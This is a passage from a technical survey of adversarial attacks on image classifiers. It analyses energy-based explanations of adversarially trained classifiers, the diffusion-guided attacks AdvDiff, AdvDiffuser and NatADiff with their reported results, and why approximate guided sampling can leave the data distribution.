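Zhu and colleagues explain this ability through the joint energy. An attack finds nearby images whose joint energy with the correct label is high, and the next training update lowers that energy. Repeating this over many images makes the energy low and flat around real data, so a sampler that moves downhill can end near natural images. In an ordinary classifier, the energy is steep around a real image and reaches lower values some distance away, which may lead the sampler to unrealistic images. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this by plotting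 the energy around a CIFAR-10 photograph in two random directions.

They tested the explanation by training ordinary classifiers on images with random noise, which also raises the joint energy, though less efficiently than an attack. The classifier trained with the strongest noise generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. At a third of that strength, the shapes were hard to make out, although the two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean images. The results support the idea that training on disturbed images matters, but also show that the disturbances need not be adversarial.

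Zhu and colleagues then generated images by following the joint energy $E(x,y)$ alone, without the marginal energy, and judged the results better. They also developed Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT), which attacks the joint energy and, like JEM, fits the image density. JEAT reached an FID of 38.24, compared with 60.90 for standard adversarial training and 38.40 for JEM. It was much more accurate than JEM under PGD, at 30.55%, but less accurate on clean images, at 85.16%.

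Their numerical evidence for a better energy is weaker. They score each model by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\|\nabla_x E(x,y)\|_2^2-\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2E(x,y)\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over real images and a lower value should mean that the model's score is closer to the true one. Ordinary training gives 6.97, adversarial training 2.83, JEM 0.330 and JEAT 0.023. But an energy that is the same for every image has no gradient and no curvature, so it scores exactly 0. It would beat all four models while generating nothing but noise. The true score would give a negative value. The figures therefore show that the energy becomes flatter around the data, which agrees with the explanation, but they don't show that it represents images well.

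We also can't infer much about the rest of pixel space from flatness near real images. Adversarial training only covers small neighbourhoods of the training images, whereas JEM's training also raises the energy of samples that start as noise. The starting point should therefore matter a lot for an adversarially trained classifier, and Mirza and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does. The experiments used CIFAR-10 networks trained on additional images from a diffusion model, with either an $\ell_\infty$ or an $\ell_2$ limit on the attacks. Besides random noise and the Gaussian start, they tested a start built from each class's mean image and its main directions of variation. The Inception Score in the table is higher when a standard classifier labels the generated images confidently and the images cover many classes.

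| Training attack | Starting point | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Random noise | 1.82 | 357.21 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Gaussian for each class | 7.18 | 64.98 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Main directions for each class | 7.66 | 97.38 |
| $\ell_2$ | Gaussian for each class | 8.75 | 27.71 |
| $\ell_2$ | Main directions for each class | 8.97 | 30.74 |

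From random noise, the $\ell_\infty$ network produced saturated colours without recognisable objects. The other starting points already contain the colours and coarse shapes of real images, so part of the generative prior comes from the starting point rather than the classifier. Scores for the starting images would show how much the classifier adds, but the comparison does not include them.

The Inception Score is also biased towards images generated this way, because a sampler that raises one classifier's confidence will tend to raise another's, whether or not the images look more natural. In Grathwohl and colleagues' results, selecting for confidence raised JEM's Inception Score from about 7.8 for unselected samples to 8.76 for the tenth that the model classified most confidently.

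A more robust classifier is not always a better image generator. Mirza and colleagues found that an older network with 49.25% robust accuracy moved towards recognisable images faster than a newer one with 70.69%. They suspect the cause is the newer network's training loss, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of cross-entropy to find attacks. However, the older network's images also became oversaturated sooner. In 2025, Mirza and colleagues reported that it is hard to get images that are both high-quality and varied from robust classifiers, and proposed better starting points for sampling and a rule for when to stop.

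Other researchers have returned to training the energy explicitly. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes the aim as assigning low energy to training data and high energy to low-density inputs, including adversarial images. An ordinary classifier under untargeted PGD does the reverse. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add adversarial training to the JEM framework because JEM trains unstably, generates poor images and has weak robustness. Grathwohl and colleagues had already found that their models regularly diverged during training, and had to restart them with a lower learning rate or more sampling steps.

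## AdvDiff and NatADiff: generating new images that a classifier misreads

An attacker can also generate a new image with a model that is separate from the victim classifier, using the classifier only to steer the image towards a misclassification. AdvDiff, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023 and published in 2024, starts from random noise and conditions a diffusion model on a class $y$, such as "mushroom", while the victim's gradient steers the image towards another label. Because the image doesn't come from a labelled photograph, the result is a classifier error only if the diffusion model actually generated a mushroom.

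### Two signals at every step

The first signal is classifier-free guidance towards $y$. It produces an ordinary reverse step, which takes the noisy image $x_t$ to a slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$ with some random variation of variance $\sigma_t^2$. The second signal then moves the result towards a wrong label $y_{\text{wrong}}$:

$$x_{t-1}^{*}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x_{t-1}).$$

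Here $p_f$ is the victim's probability and $s$ is the guidance strength. Dai and colleagues derive the shift from the same linear approximation that Zhang and colleagues used.

AdvDiff gives the victim classifier the noisy image rather than the denoised estimate. An ordinary classifier cannot recognize the object in an image that is mostly noise, so the second signal does little in the early steps. By the time the mushroom is visible, $\sigma_t^2$ is small, so the pushes are small too. A classifier trained on noisy images would help, but Dai and colleagues leave that to future work.

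For ImageNet they use latent diffusion with the deterministic DDIM sampler. Its steps have no variance, so the formula above would remove the push altogether. They add the victim's gradient $g_t$ to the score instead, which changes the predicted noise to

$$\tilde\epsilon_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g_t,$$

where $\tilde\epsilon_t$ is the prediction after classifier-free guidance and $g_t$ is the gradient, at the noisy image $x_t$, of the victim's log probability for the wrong label. A multiplier on the gradient again sets its strength.

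### Adjusting the noise between runs

Some starting noise leads to pictures that the victim reads correctly despite the pushes. AdvDiff therefore generates the whole picture several times and changes the starting noise $x_T$ after each run:

$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x_0).$$

The gradient is computed at the finished image $x_0$, which the victim model can classify, and $a$ is a second guidance strength. The variance $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is close to 1 for pure noise. The update adds to the noise the pattern that would have made the wrong label more probable for the finished image. The derivation assumes that pure noise and a finished image are close together, so the update is more a heuristic than a consequence of Bayes' rule.

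On ImageNet, AdvDiff makes five such runs and returns the last image that the classifier mislabeled, so an attack succeeds if any of the five runs does. More runs raise the success rate, but they also move the starting noise away from the Gaussian distribution on which the diffusion model was trained, and the images get worse. Very large guidance strengths also spoil the images, which have noisy textures at $s=10$ (the usual value is 0.7).

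### The distribution that AdvDiff aims for

Dai and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as samples from

$$p(x\mid y,\ f(x)\neq y),$$

the distribution of images of class $y$, restricted to those that the victim $f$ gets wrong. Every exact sample would be an ordinary picture of its class.

In principle, an attacker could do this without gradients by generating images of class $y$ and discarding those that the victim model classifies correctly. If the victim misclassified one generated image in twenty, each adversarial example would take twenty draws on average. This method would be a useful baseline, because any drop in image quality relative to it would be due to guidance. Dai and colleagues do not include this baseline or report how often the victim misclassifies unguided images.

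When the attacker wants a particular wrong label, generating images and discarding those that don't receive it may take far too long, since the victim classifier might label a mushroom "banana" only once in many thousands of images. Guidance is faster because it steers sampling towards images to which the victim assigns a higher probability of "banana". Guidance keeps rewarding higher probabilities after the label has changed, so the sampler favours confident mistakes over less confident ones, and its images need not follow the distribution above.

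### Results on ImageNet

The table shows results against ResNet-50, with and without purification by a diffusion model. Precision and recall compare the generated images with real ones. The GAN attack applies the method of Song, Kushman and colleagues to BigGAN, a large generator for ImageNet.

| Method | Success (%) | Success after purification (%) | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
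| Latent diffusion, no attack | – | – | 12.3 | 385.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8 | 41.6 | 16.2 | 343.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5 | 75.2 | 22.8 | 220.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4 | 28.9 | 26.8 | 206.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| BigGAN, no attack | – | – | 19.3 | 250.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| GAN attack on BigGAN | 96.8 | 40.1 | 25.4 | 129.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Targeted AdvDiff has the lowest FID of the attacks, but much of its lead comes from using a better generator than the GAN attack uses. AdvDiff raised its diffusion model's FID by 32%, and the GAN attack raised BigGAN's by the same proportion. AdvDiff did reduce precision less, by 0.04 compared with 0.14 for the GAN attack.

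The Inception Score relies on a classifier, an Inception network, so it falls when an attack also fools that network. The targeted AdvDiff images fooled Inception-v3 14.9% of the time and their score fell by 11%, while the untargeted images fooled it 42.7% of the time and their score fell by 43%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this transfer heavily affects the score.

The untargeted version has no chosen wrong label and follows $-\nabla\log p_f(y\mid x)$, which lowers the victim's probability for the intended class. It transfers better, fooling a deeper ResNet 52.0% of the time compared with 20.5% for the targeted version. AutoAttack, a suite of norm-bounded attacks, reached 32.5% on that network, so removing the pixel limit did not by itself help the targeted attack transfer.

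The untargeted version has its clearest advantage after purification, but this figure is hard to interpret without labels from people. Lowering the probability of "mushroom" might exploit a quirk of the network, and it might also remove the features by which people recognise a mushroom. Purification would tend to undo the first change but not the second, so a picture that no longer looks like a mushroom would survive the defence and count as a successful attack. Some of the remaining errors also come from the defence or the generator. AutoAttack on pictures from the same diffusion model still succeeded 22.2% of the time after purification.

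### AdvDiffuser: a norm-bounded attack inside the sampler

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) had already combined an attack with diffusion sampling. After each denoising step, it runs PGD on the partly denoised image to raise the victim classifier's loss for class $y$. PGD may move the image only a limited $\ell_2$ distance, proportional to the noise variance $\beta_t$ at that step, and stops as soon as the victim misclassifies the image. The next denoising step then removes whatever looks like noise. On ImageNet, the method uses 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD steps each, so one image can require up to 10,000 gradient computations.

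AdvDiff adds the gradient with its magnitude intact, so pixels that have little effect on the classifier change little. AdvDiffuser takes the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does, which changes those pixels as much as the important ones. Dai and colleagues argue that denoising removes much of such a perturbation, so the attack has to be stronger, which lowers image quality. AdvDiffuser can also start from a photograph, in which case it maps the regions that matter most for the true class and keeps them close to the original while the attack changes the rest.

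Chen and colleagues tested AdvDiffuser by generating faces from noise to fool an adversarially trained gender classifier. It succeeded 99.1% of the time with an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and 15.6 for the GAN attack. AdvDiffuser's worse ImageNet figures in the table come from Dai and colleagues' own implementation. AdvDiffuser is also untargeted, so the fair comparison is with untargeted AdvDiff. This reduces the difference in FID from 10.6 to 4.0, but the difference in precision is still large.

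### Where the label comes from

In their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, Dai and colleagues replace the label that people give with the generator's instruction:

$$\{x=\mathcal{G}(z_{\text{adv}},y)\;:\;f(x)\neq y\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the generator and $z_{\text{adv}}$ is its altered input. This definition counts flipped-label images, such as a banana generated when the instruction was "mushroom", as adversarial. Dai and colleagues' evidence that AdvDiff mostly avoids such images on ImageNet consists of example pictures and precision and recall scores.

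In their usual form, precision is the share of generated images whose features lie near those of real images, and recall is the share of real images whose features lie near those of generated ones. If all classes are pooled, neither depends on which class the generator was supposed to draw, so a convincing banana counts towards precision even if the generator was asked for something else. Dai and colleagues interpret the rise in BigGAN's recall from 0.21 to 0.35 as a sign of flipped labels. But an attack that made the images more varied would also raise recall, and their table marks higher recall as better.

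The only human evaluation used MNIST. Twenty participants each looked at 50 digits from each attack and marked those whose label had flipped. They reported flips in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for the GAN attack. AdvDiff's nominal success rate on MNIST was between 86.5% and 94.2%, depending on the victim classifier, and flipped digits could account for up to about ten points of that. The GAN attack also did much worse here than in the study by Song, Kushman and colleagues, where crowd workers confirmed the intended digit for at least about 87% of the images. The two studies used different victims and settings, so AdvDiff's fourfold advantage may depend on how well the GAN attack was tuned for this comparison.

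Training classifiers on the generated images gives some indirect evidence about whether their labels are correct. Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on AdvDiffuser images. Accuracy on clean test images was 94.7% with ordinary training, 81.8% with images made from photographs, and 61.2% with images generated from noise. Many wrong labels would cause such a drop, but poor image quality or an overly strong attack could too. On MNIST, by contrast, Dai and colleagues trained on AdvDiff images without any loss of clean accuracy. This training raised accuracy against new AdvDiff images from 7.9% to about 32%, while PGD training raised it only to 13.5%.

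### Learning from mistakes on real photographs

Classifiers also misread ordinary, unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues published a collection of these in 2021, called ImageNet-A, and Collins, French and colleagues (2025) use it in *NatADiff* as a model of what adversarial images should look like. Many of the mistakes seem to come from context. For example, ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside a bank of snow as a snowplow, and its gradient for "snowplow" is concentrated around the bus and the snow. Other networks often make the same mistakes, presumably because they learned the same shortcuts from similar data.

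Collins and colleagues argue that AdvDiff does not produce mistakes of this kind. A diffusion model keeps the picture near natural images, and an ordinary classifier has a decision boundary very close to most of them, so the easiest way to fool the classifier while staying near natural images is to perturb a normal picture slightly. When they generated a picture with and without the victim classifier's gradient, the difference was barely visible. AdvDiff therefore resembles a norm-bounded attack on an image the diffusion model has just generated, even though it has no norm bound.

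NatADiff changes three parts of the procedure. The first is the classifier's input. The attack computes the denoised estimate, decodes it into pixels and makes several transformed copies, for example by rotating or cropping it. It then averages the victim's logits over the copies before computing the gradient. A fine pattern that fools the classifier in one exact position rarely works in all the copies, so averaging weakens its effect. A visible feature of the wrong class survives a small rotation, so it still contributes to the gradient.

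The attack also scales this gradient to a fixed length, so the push stays equally strong even when the victim is already convinced.

The second change is what Collins and colleagues call adversarial boundary guidance. Stable Diffusion takes its instructions as text, so they can ask it for both classes at once, with a prompt such as "banana and burger". Let $v_y$ be the difference between the predicted noise with the prompt for the true class and with no prompt, and let $v_{\text{both}}$ be the same difference for the prompt that names both classes. The predicted noise becomes

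$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}}.$$

The weights $\omega$ and $\rho$ are both 7.5. The parameter $\mu$ controls how strongly the sampler is steered towards the region the two classes share. At the usual $\mu=0.2$, the true class alone gets a weight of 6 and the pair of classes gets 1.5. The sampler also adds the victim classifier's gradient once the noise falls below a certain level.

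The third change repairs damage from these pushes. After a step from $t$ to $t-1$, the sampler adds noise to return to level $t$ and repeats the step. Collins and colleagues call this time-travel sampling and do it five times per step from step 800 down to step 500 of 1,000. With each repetition, the diffusion model can turn an awkward mixture into a coherent picture. If the finished image does not fool the victim, the attack starts again with a stronger gradient, up to five times in all. One image takes about 103 seconds, compared with 13.5 for guidance by the victim alone.

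### Success and transfer

Collins and colleagues chose the wrong label either at random or by taking the class whose name is closest to the true one in CLIP's embedding space. They call the second version untargeted, although it also aims at a single label. They made 2,000 images per run and also ran victim guidance alone on Stable Diffusion, as AdvDiff does with its own diffusion model. The table covers attacks computed against ResNet-50. Its averages exclude that model and count any label other than the true one as a success. DiffAttack and ACA use a diffusion model to edit existing photographs.

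| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50 (%) | Average over eight other networks (%) | FID to validation images | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 5.3 | 5.7 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 7.3 | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 78.8 | 49.6 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Victim guidance alone, random label | 99.6 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Victim guidance alone, similar label | 99.9 | 38.9 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
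| NatADiff, random label | 96.9 | 51.8 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3 | 64.3 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff fools other networks, including two adversarially trained ones, more often than any competing method does. It fooled those two 55% to 67% of the time. The comparison doesn't include images of the class that Stable Diffusion generated without any attack. Its first row uses real photographs, which networks may misread less often than generated images.

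If victim guidance only added a slight perturbation, its images should transfer about as poorly as PGD's, at around 7%, but they transferred at 31.4%. The rates on the other networks were also mostly between 30% and 40% when the victim was Inception-v3 or a large transformer. The rate hardly depends on the victim, which suggests that the pictures themselves are the cause. Stable Diffusion may misunderstand a class name or draw the wrong breed of dog.

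Two further results agree with this. When Collins and colleagues set NatADiff's gradient very low, it fooled ResNet-50 with 38% of 50 images, and the other networks with 26% to 38%. In another test, classifying transformed copies of each image and averaging the predictions reduced the success of victim guidance with random labels from 99.6% to 35.2% on ResNet-50, close to its rate on networks it had not used. So perhaps 30% of the generated images would count as successes without any attack. NatADiff's transfer rate with random labels would then be about 20 points above this level, instead of 46 points above the rate for photographs.

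Most of those 20 points remain without the prompt that names both classes. With the prompt removed ($\mu=0$), NatADiff still fooled the other networks 46.7% of the time, compared with 51.8% at $\mu=0.2$. With the prompt but without the transformed copies, the rate was 42.4%. Setting $\mu$ to 0.5 gave 65.9%, but Collins and colleagues found that large values sometimes produced pictures of both objects, or of the wrong class alone.

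High transfer can also result from flawed images. When NatADiff attacked the large transformer using random labels, its images fooled the other eight networks 70.0% of the time. But their Inception Score was only 15.3, and many had obvious artefacts, which Collins and colleagues believe inflated the success rate. They suspect that the transformer separates unrelated classes so well that the diffusion model could not generate a plausible image on the wrong side of the boundary.

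NatADiff is also more robust to purification than victim guidance alone. After purification, its success rates on ResNet-50 were 56.3% for random labels and 71.3% for similar ones, while the rates for victim guidance alone fell to 35.0% and 42.4%.

### Do the images resemble real mistakes?

Collins and colleagues use FID to compare each set of images with ImageNet-A, assuming that a lower distance means the images more closely resemble natural errors. NatADiff with random labels scores 77.3, compared with 92.4 for victim guidance alone. But setting $\mu=0$ gives 78.9, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the other changes to the procedure.

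DiffAttack, which makes small changes to existing photographs, scores slightly lower still, at 76.8. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the original photographs, which they say were already close to ImageNet-A, but their own figures contradict this, since the unaltered photographs scored 94.7. Three quite different attacks all brought the photographs closer to ImageNet-A. One possible reason is that FID uses the internal features of an Inception network. Different networks often misclassify the same images, and the features of a misclassified image may resemble those of the photographs in ImageNet-A regardless of what caused the error.

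The version with similar labels transfers best, but its images least resemble natural errors. Their distance to ImageNet-A is 95.9, no better than for ordinary photographs. This is a further difficulty because strong transfer was supposed to indicate that the attack exploits the same shortcuts that cause natural errors. Collins and colleagues argue that natural errors often mix features of very different classes, whereas their similarity rule pairs closely related ones.

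FID values from the two papers cannot be compared directly, because FID is higher when computed from fewer images. NatADiff's FID to the validation set was 66.5 with 2,000 images and 201.1 with 150 images made with the same settings.

### A wrong answer or an ambiguous picture?

If a picture contains features of both a burger and a banana, the label "banana" is not clearly wrong. ImageNet classifiers must give a single best label, but some pictures have two defensible labels, and others, such as a picture of an object halfway between two species, may have none. This objection is most serious for NatADiff, because the prompt for every picture names the wrong class.

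Collins and colleagues justify the prompt by the role of context in natural errors, but the prompt can add more than context. Although snow often appears with snowplows, "snowplow" is still the wrong label for a school bus in snow, however much snow there is. With the prompt "snowplow and school bus", the diffusion model may generate an actual snowplow, and "snowplow" would then be a correct label.

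A simple calculation shows why victim guidance also leads towards ambiguous pictures. Collins and colleagues note that AdvDiff treats the two labels as independent given the image, so it favours images with a high value of

$$p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_f(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x).$$

Suppose $p(y\mid x)$ is the share of people who would call the image a burger. For a clear burger it might be 0.99, and a good classifier would give "banana" a probability of 0.01, so the last two factors multiply to about 0.01. For an image that people split evenly between burger and banana, a good classifier would give "banana" a probability of 0.5, and the product is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If 99% of people see a burger but the classifier gives "banana" a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.89, so the attack favours genuine errors like this when it can find them. When the classifier makes few errors, ambiguous images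 are the next best choice, unless they are so rare that the prior $p(x)$ rules them out. Attacks on a better classifier should therefore produce more hybrids, and more artefacts when plausible hybrids do not exist.

High transfer could mean that several networks share a shortcut, or that they all detect a banana that is really there, as Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues observed of other attacks with strong transfer. In plots of ResNet-50's internal features, NatADiff's images form clusters between the real images of the two classes. Either a shortcut error or a true mixture could appear there, and the features come from the network under attack, so the plots don't show which explanation is right.

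To test the labels, Collins and colleagues showed 22 participants 60 NatADiff images each and asked whether each image contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. Participants chose the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. This is much better evidence than precision and recall, and it suggests that the wrong class rarely replaces the true one at $\mu=0.2$. However, the reported answers do not include "both", so a participant who saw a burger with a banana beside it would probably have chosen the burger. The study also used only 148 easily recognised classes, which excluded most fine distinctions, such as those between similar dog breeds. The similarity rule would often choose its wrong label from among such closely related classes, and a mixture of two of them can look like a real crossbreed.

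A stricter counting rule would remove some of the doubt. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, describe an attack that edits photographs according to written instructions, such as a change of weather or background. If an instruction names an ImageNet class and the classifier then predicts that class, they count the attack as a failure. This affected at most 6.5% of their instructions. By the same rule, every NatADiff image that received its intended wrong label would count as a failure, because the prompt always names that label.

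That rule would be too strict for some of the images. With $\mu=0$ the prompt names only the true class, and NatADiff still fooled ResNet-50 95.2% of the time. Even then, the gradient through the transformed copies can add visible parts of the wrong class to the image, as Collins and colleagues intended. Asking people to list everything they see in these images could show how often that happens, but the study with participants covered only images made at $\mu=0.2$.

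## Why guided sampling can leave the data distribution

AdvDiff and NatADiff rely on a diffusion model to keep an image plausible while the victim classifier's gradient pulls it towards an error. A short argument suggests that this should always work. With $p(x)$ as the density of natural images, and the victim's loss $f(x)\ge 0$ and its weight $c$ as in the product attack, the target distribution is

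$$p^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{-cf(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-cf(x)}\big].$$

Wherever $p(x)$ is zero, $p^*(x)$ is also zero, regardless of the classifier's output or how large $c$ is. An exact sampler with an exact prior would therefore only return images that the data distribution can produce. Real attacks use a learned prior and an approximate sampler, and errors in either can produce images outside the data distribution.

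### Small flaws in the prior can grow

An energy-based model gives positive density to every image with finite energy, so multiplying by $e^{-cf}$ rules nothing out. A diffusion model that adds Gaussian noise at each step can also produce any image in principle. What matters is how much probability the prior gives to bad images and how strongly the classifier's factor favours them. Since $e^{-cf}$ is at most 1, any set $A$ of images satisfies

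$$p^*(A)\le \frac{p(A)}{Z}.$$

With cross-entropy loss and $c=1$, $Z$ is the average probability the victim assigns to the wrong label on the prior's images. If the victim is accurate, $Z$ is tiny, so the bound allows a very large increase.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the prior's mushroom pictures is malformed, and the victim assigns "banana" a probability of 0.5 on the malformed pictures and 0.00001 on the well-formed ones. The malformed pictures then contribute $0.0001\times0.5=0.00005$ to $Z$, and the well-formed ones contribute about 0.00001. Even with a perfect sampler, five out of six samples from $p^*$ would be malformed. The malformed share rises as the classifier gets better on well-formed pictures, which may partly explain why NatADiff's images had so many artefacts when the victim was a large transformer.

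The same arithmetic favours real but rare images, such as a mushroom with a curved yellow stalk. An attacker hopes to find these images, which are in the support of the data distribution, but they are hard to reach. *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the reversed score, which points towards lower density, is perpendicular to the data manifold. A sampler that follows it to look for rare images may therefore leave the manifold.

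### The exact guidance at a noisy step

A diffusion sampler needs the score of its target distribution at every noise level. Adding noise to $p^*$ gives

$$p^*_t(x_t)=\int q(x_t\mid x_0)\,\frac{p(x_0)\,e^{-cf(x_0)}}{Z}\,dx_0=\frac{p_t(x_t)}{Z}\int p(x_0\mid x_t)\,e^{-cf(x_0)}\,dx_0,$$

where the second step uses Bayes' rule to replace $q(x_t\mid x_0)\,p(x_0)$ by $p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0\mid x_t)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes $Z$:

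$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p^*_t(x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-cf(x_0)}\mid x_t\big].$$

The first term is the diffusion model's own score. The second is the correct guidance, which averages over every clean image that could have led to $x_t$. More generally, *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding noise to a product of two distributions does not give the product of the two noised distributions, so the score of the noised product is not the sum of their scores.

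Computing the average would require many clean images for each noisy one, each from its own sampler run. The usual shortcut is to evaluate the loss once, at the denoised estimate, and use $-c\,\nabla_{x_t}f(\hat x_{0|t})$. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) traces this shortcut to a 2023 method by Chung and colleagues for restoring damaged photographs. Zhang and colleagues' attack and NatADiff both use it.

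The two versions have the same gradient late in sampling, when only one clean image remains plausible, and in the earlier Gaussian example with a linear loss, where they differ only by a constant. Neither condition holds for most of a real run.

### Two possible clean images

Suppose an image has a single pixel, and that given $x_t$ the clean value $x_0$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The denoised estimate is the average, 0, which is not a data point. Let $f(1)=0$, $f(-1)=2$, $f(0)=5$ and $c=1$. The exact effective loss is

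$$-\log\Big(\tfrac12e^{0}+\tfrac12e^{-2}\Big)\approx0.57,$$

while the substitute is $f(0)=5$. The exact formula never looks at $f(0)$, because the clean image cannot be 0.

The sampler follows the slope of the loss $f$ rather than its value, so the damage depends on how $f$ behaves between the data points. The parabola $f(x)=5-x-4x^2$ passes through all three values. A negative slope pushes the estimate towards $+1$, where the loss is lowest. The table varies the probability that the clean value is $+1$.

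| Probability of $+1$ | Denoised estimate | Exact loss | Substitute loss | Exact slope | Substitute slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.5 | −0.55 | −5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.57 | 5 | −0.76 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.05 | 4.5 | −1.23 | +3 |

In the last row, the substitute moves the estimate the wrong way, towards $-1$, because that is the quickest way down from the hump in the middle.

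The opposite shape is worse for plausibility. If $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=f(-1)=5$, the exact effective loss is 5 whatever the probabilities are, so exact guidance has no effect. The substitute pushes the estimate towards 0 and opposes movement away from it. For photographs, 0 corresponds to a blurred average of several pictures. An attack is especially likely to meet this case because ordinary classifiers make many more errors off the manifold than on it. If the push is weak, later denoising steps may still move the sample to one of the real pictures.

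LGD-MC, a baseline in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024), averages over several random points around the estimate (ten in that comparison). This is closer to the exact formula, but the points need to fall where the clean images are. He et al. ran LGD-MC on faces with its spread set to a tenth of the noise level. With a spread like that, all ten points in the example would land near 0.

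### Noisy inputs, strong guidance and coarse steps

AdvDiff has a different error because Dai and colleagues give the victim classifier the noisy image itself. At $c=1$, the exact guidance is the gradient of the log of an average, which is the victim's probability for the wrong label averaged over the possible clean images given the noisy one. The victim was never trained on noisy images, so its output for one has no fixed relation to that average. An attacker could train a second network, using cross-entropy loss, to predict the victim's clean-image output from the noisy image. The network's optimal output is the required average.

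That remedy is exact only at $c=1$. Du and colleagues argue that multiplying a classifier's gradient by a guidance strength $\lambda$ does not, contrary to common belief, sample from the prior times the classifier's probability to the power $\lambda$. Exact guidance for that target raises the probability to the power $\lambda$ before averaging over possible clean images, whereas the usual procedure averages first. Suppose two clean images are equally likely, the victim gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, and $\lambda=10$. As the first image becomes more likely, the exact log average rises at a rate of 2. The usual procedure gives a rate of 16, which is eight times too large.

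Step size adds its own error, because the Gaussian and linear approximations behind guidance hold only for small steps. Large steps can also take the image to places where the diffusion network has had no training. He and colleagues build on a result about where noisy images lie. If clean images fill a flat $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional pixel space, their noisy versions concentrate at a distance of about

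$$\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)(d-k)}$$

from the suitably shrunken subspace. With $d=784$, $k=10$ and a noise variance of 0.25, that distance is about 13.9 and typically varies by only 0.35.

However, this distance can fail to show a large shift in a single direction. A push of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the current noise changes the distance by about 0.04, well within the normal variation, but moves the image by two standard deviations of the noise along that direction. A classifier's gradient may push the same way over many steps, building up a pattern that would hardly ever occur in random noise. The network may then preserve the pattern as part of the picture.

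Ho and Salimans raised a related concern in 2022, when they introduced classifier-free guidance. Ordinary classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, so it can act as an adversarial attack on that classifier. An image guided toward "mushroom" may partly be a pattern that the classifier wrongly classifies as a mushroom. Ho and Salimans asked whether guidance improves FID and the Inception Score simply because both rely on classifiers. Their own method improved such scores without using a classifier gradient, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The adversarial effect of classifier guidance can raise an attacker's success rate, but it tends to make the images less plausible.

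### Correcting the sampler with Markov chains

Du and colleagues keep the summed scores and change the sampler. At each noise level, the summed scores define a distribution that differs from the noised version of the target. As the noise falls to zero, these distributions change from nearly pure noise to the correct product distribution. The sampler only needs to converge to each distribution before moving to the next, so it takes several steps of a Markov chain method such as Langevin dynamics at every noise level.

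By the same reasoning, an attacker can keep using the denoised estimate. At zero noise the estimate equals the image, so $f(\hat x_{0|t})$ becomes $f(x)$, and a wrong value at an earlier step has no lasting effect if the chain runs long enough to settle.

Du and colleagues first tested the idea in two dimensions, on the product of a ring and a narrow strip. The average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product was −6.47 with ordinary reverse diffusion and 2.40 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each sample momentum so that it travels farther. When reverse diffusion was given enough extra steps to use as much compute as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, it reached only −2.92. Coarse steps therefore explain only part of the error.

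Du and colleagues guided a diffusion model on ImageNet towards a chosen class, using a classifier trained on noisy images. They counted a generated image as correct if a second classifier, trained on clean images, assigned the chosen class a probability above 50%. Some of their samplers include a Metropolis correction, which accepts or rejects each move to cancel the errors from finite step size. The correction requires an energy, so they also trained a model that outputs one.

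| Diffusion model | Sampler | Correct class (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Ordinary reverse diffusion | 18.64 | 30.46 |
| Score | Langevin | 65.81 | 30.49 |
| Score | Hamiltonian | 89.93 | 26.89 |
| Energy | Ordinary reverse diffusion | 18.60 | 33.58 |
| Energy | Langevin with correction | 83.65 | 32.22 |
| Energy | Hamiltonian with correction | 94.61 | 30.52 |

The choice of sampler had a large effect on how often the images had the intended class and a modest effect on FID. Langevin dynamics more than tripled how often the images had the intended class and left FID unchanged. Du and colleagues did not test attacks, but if the result carries over to them, a better sampler would mainly raise the success rate and might do little for realism.

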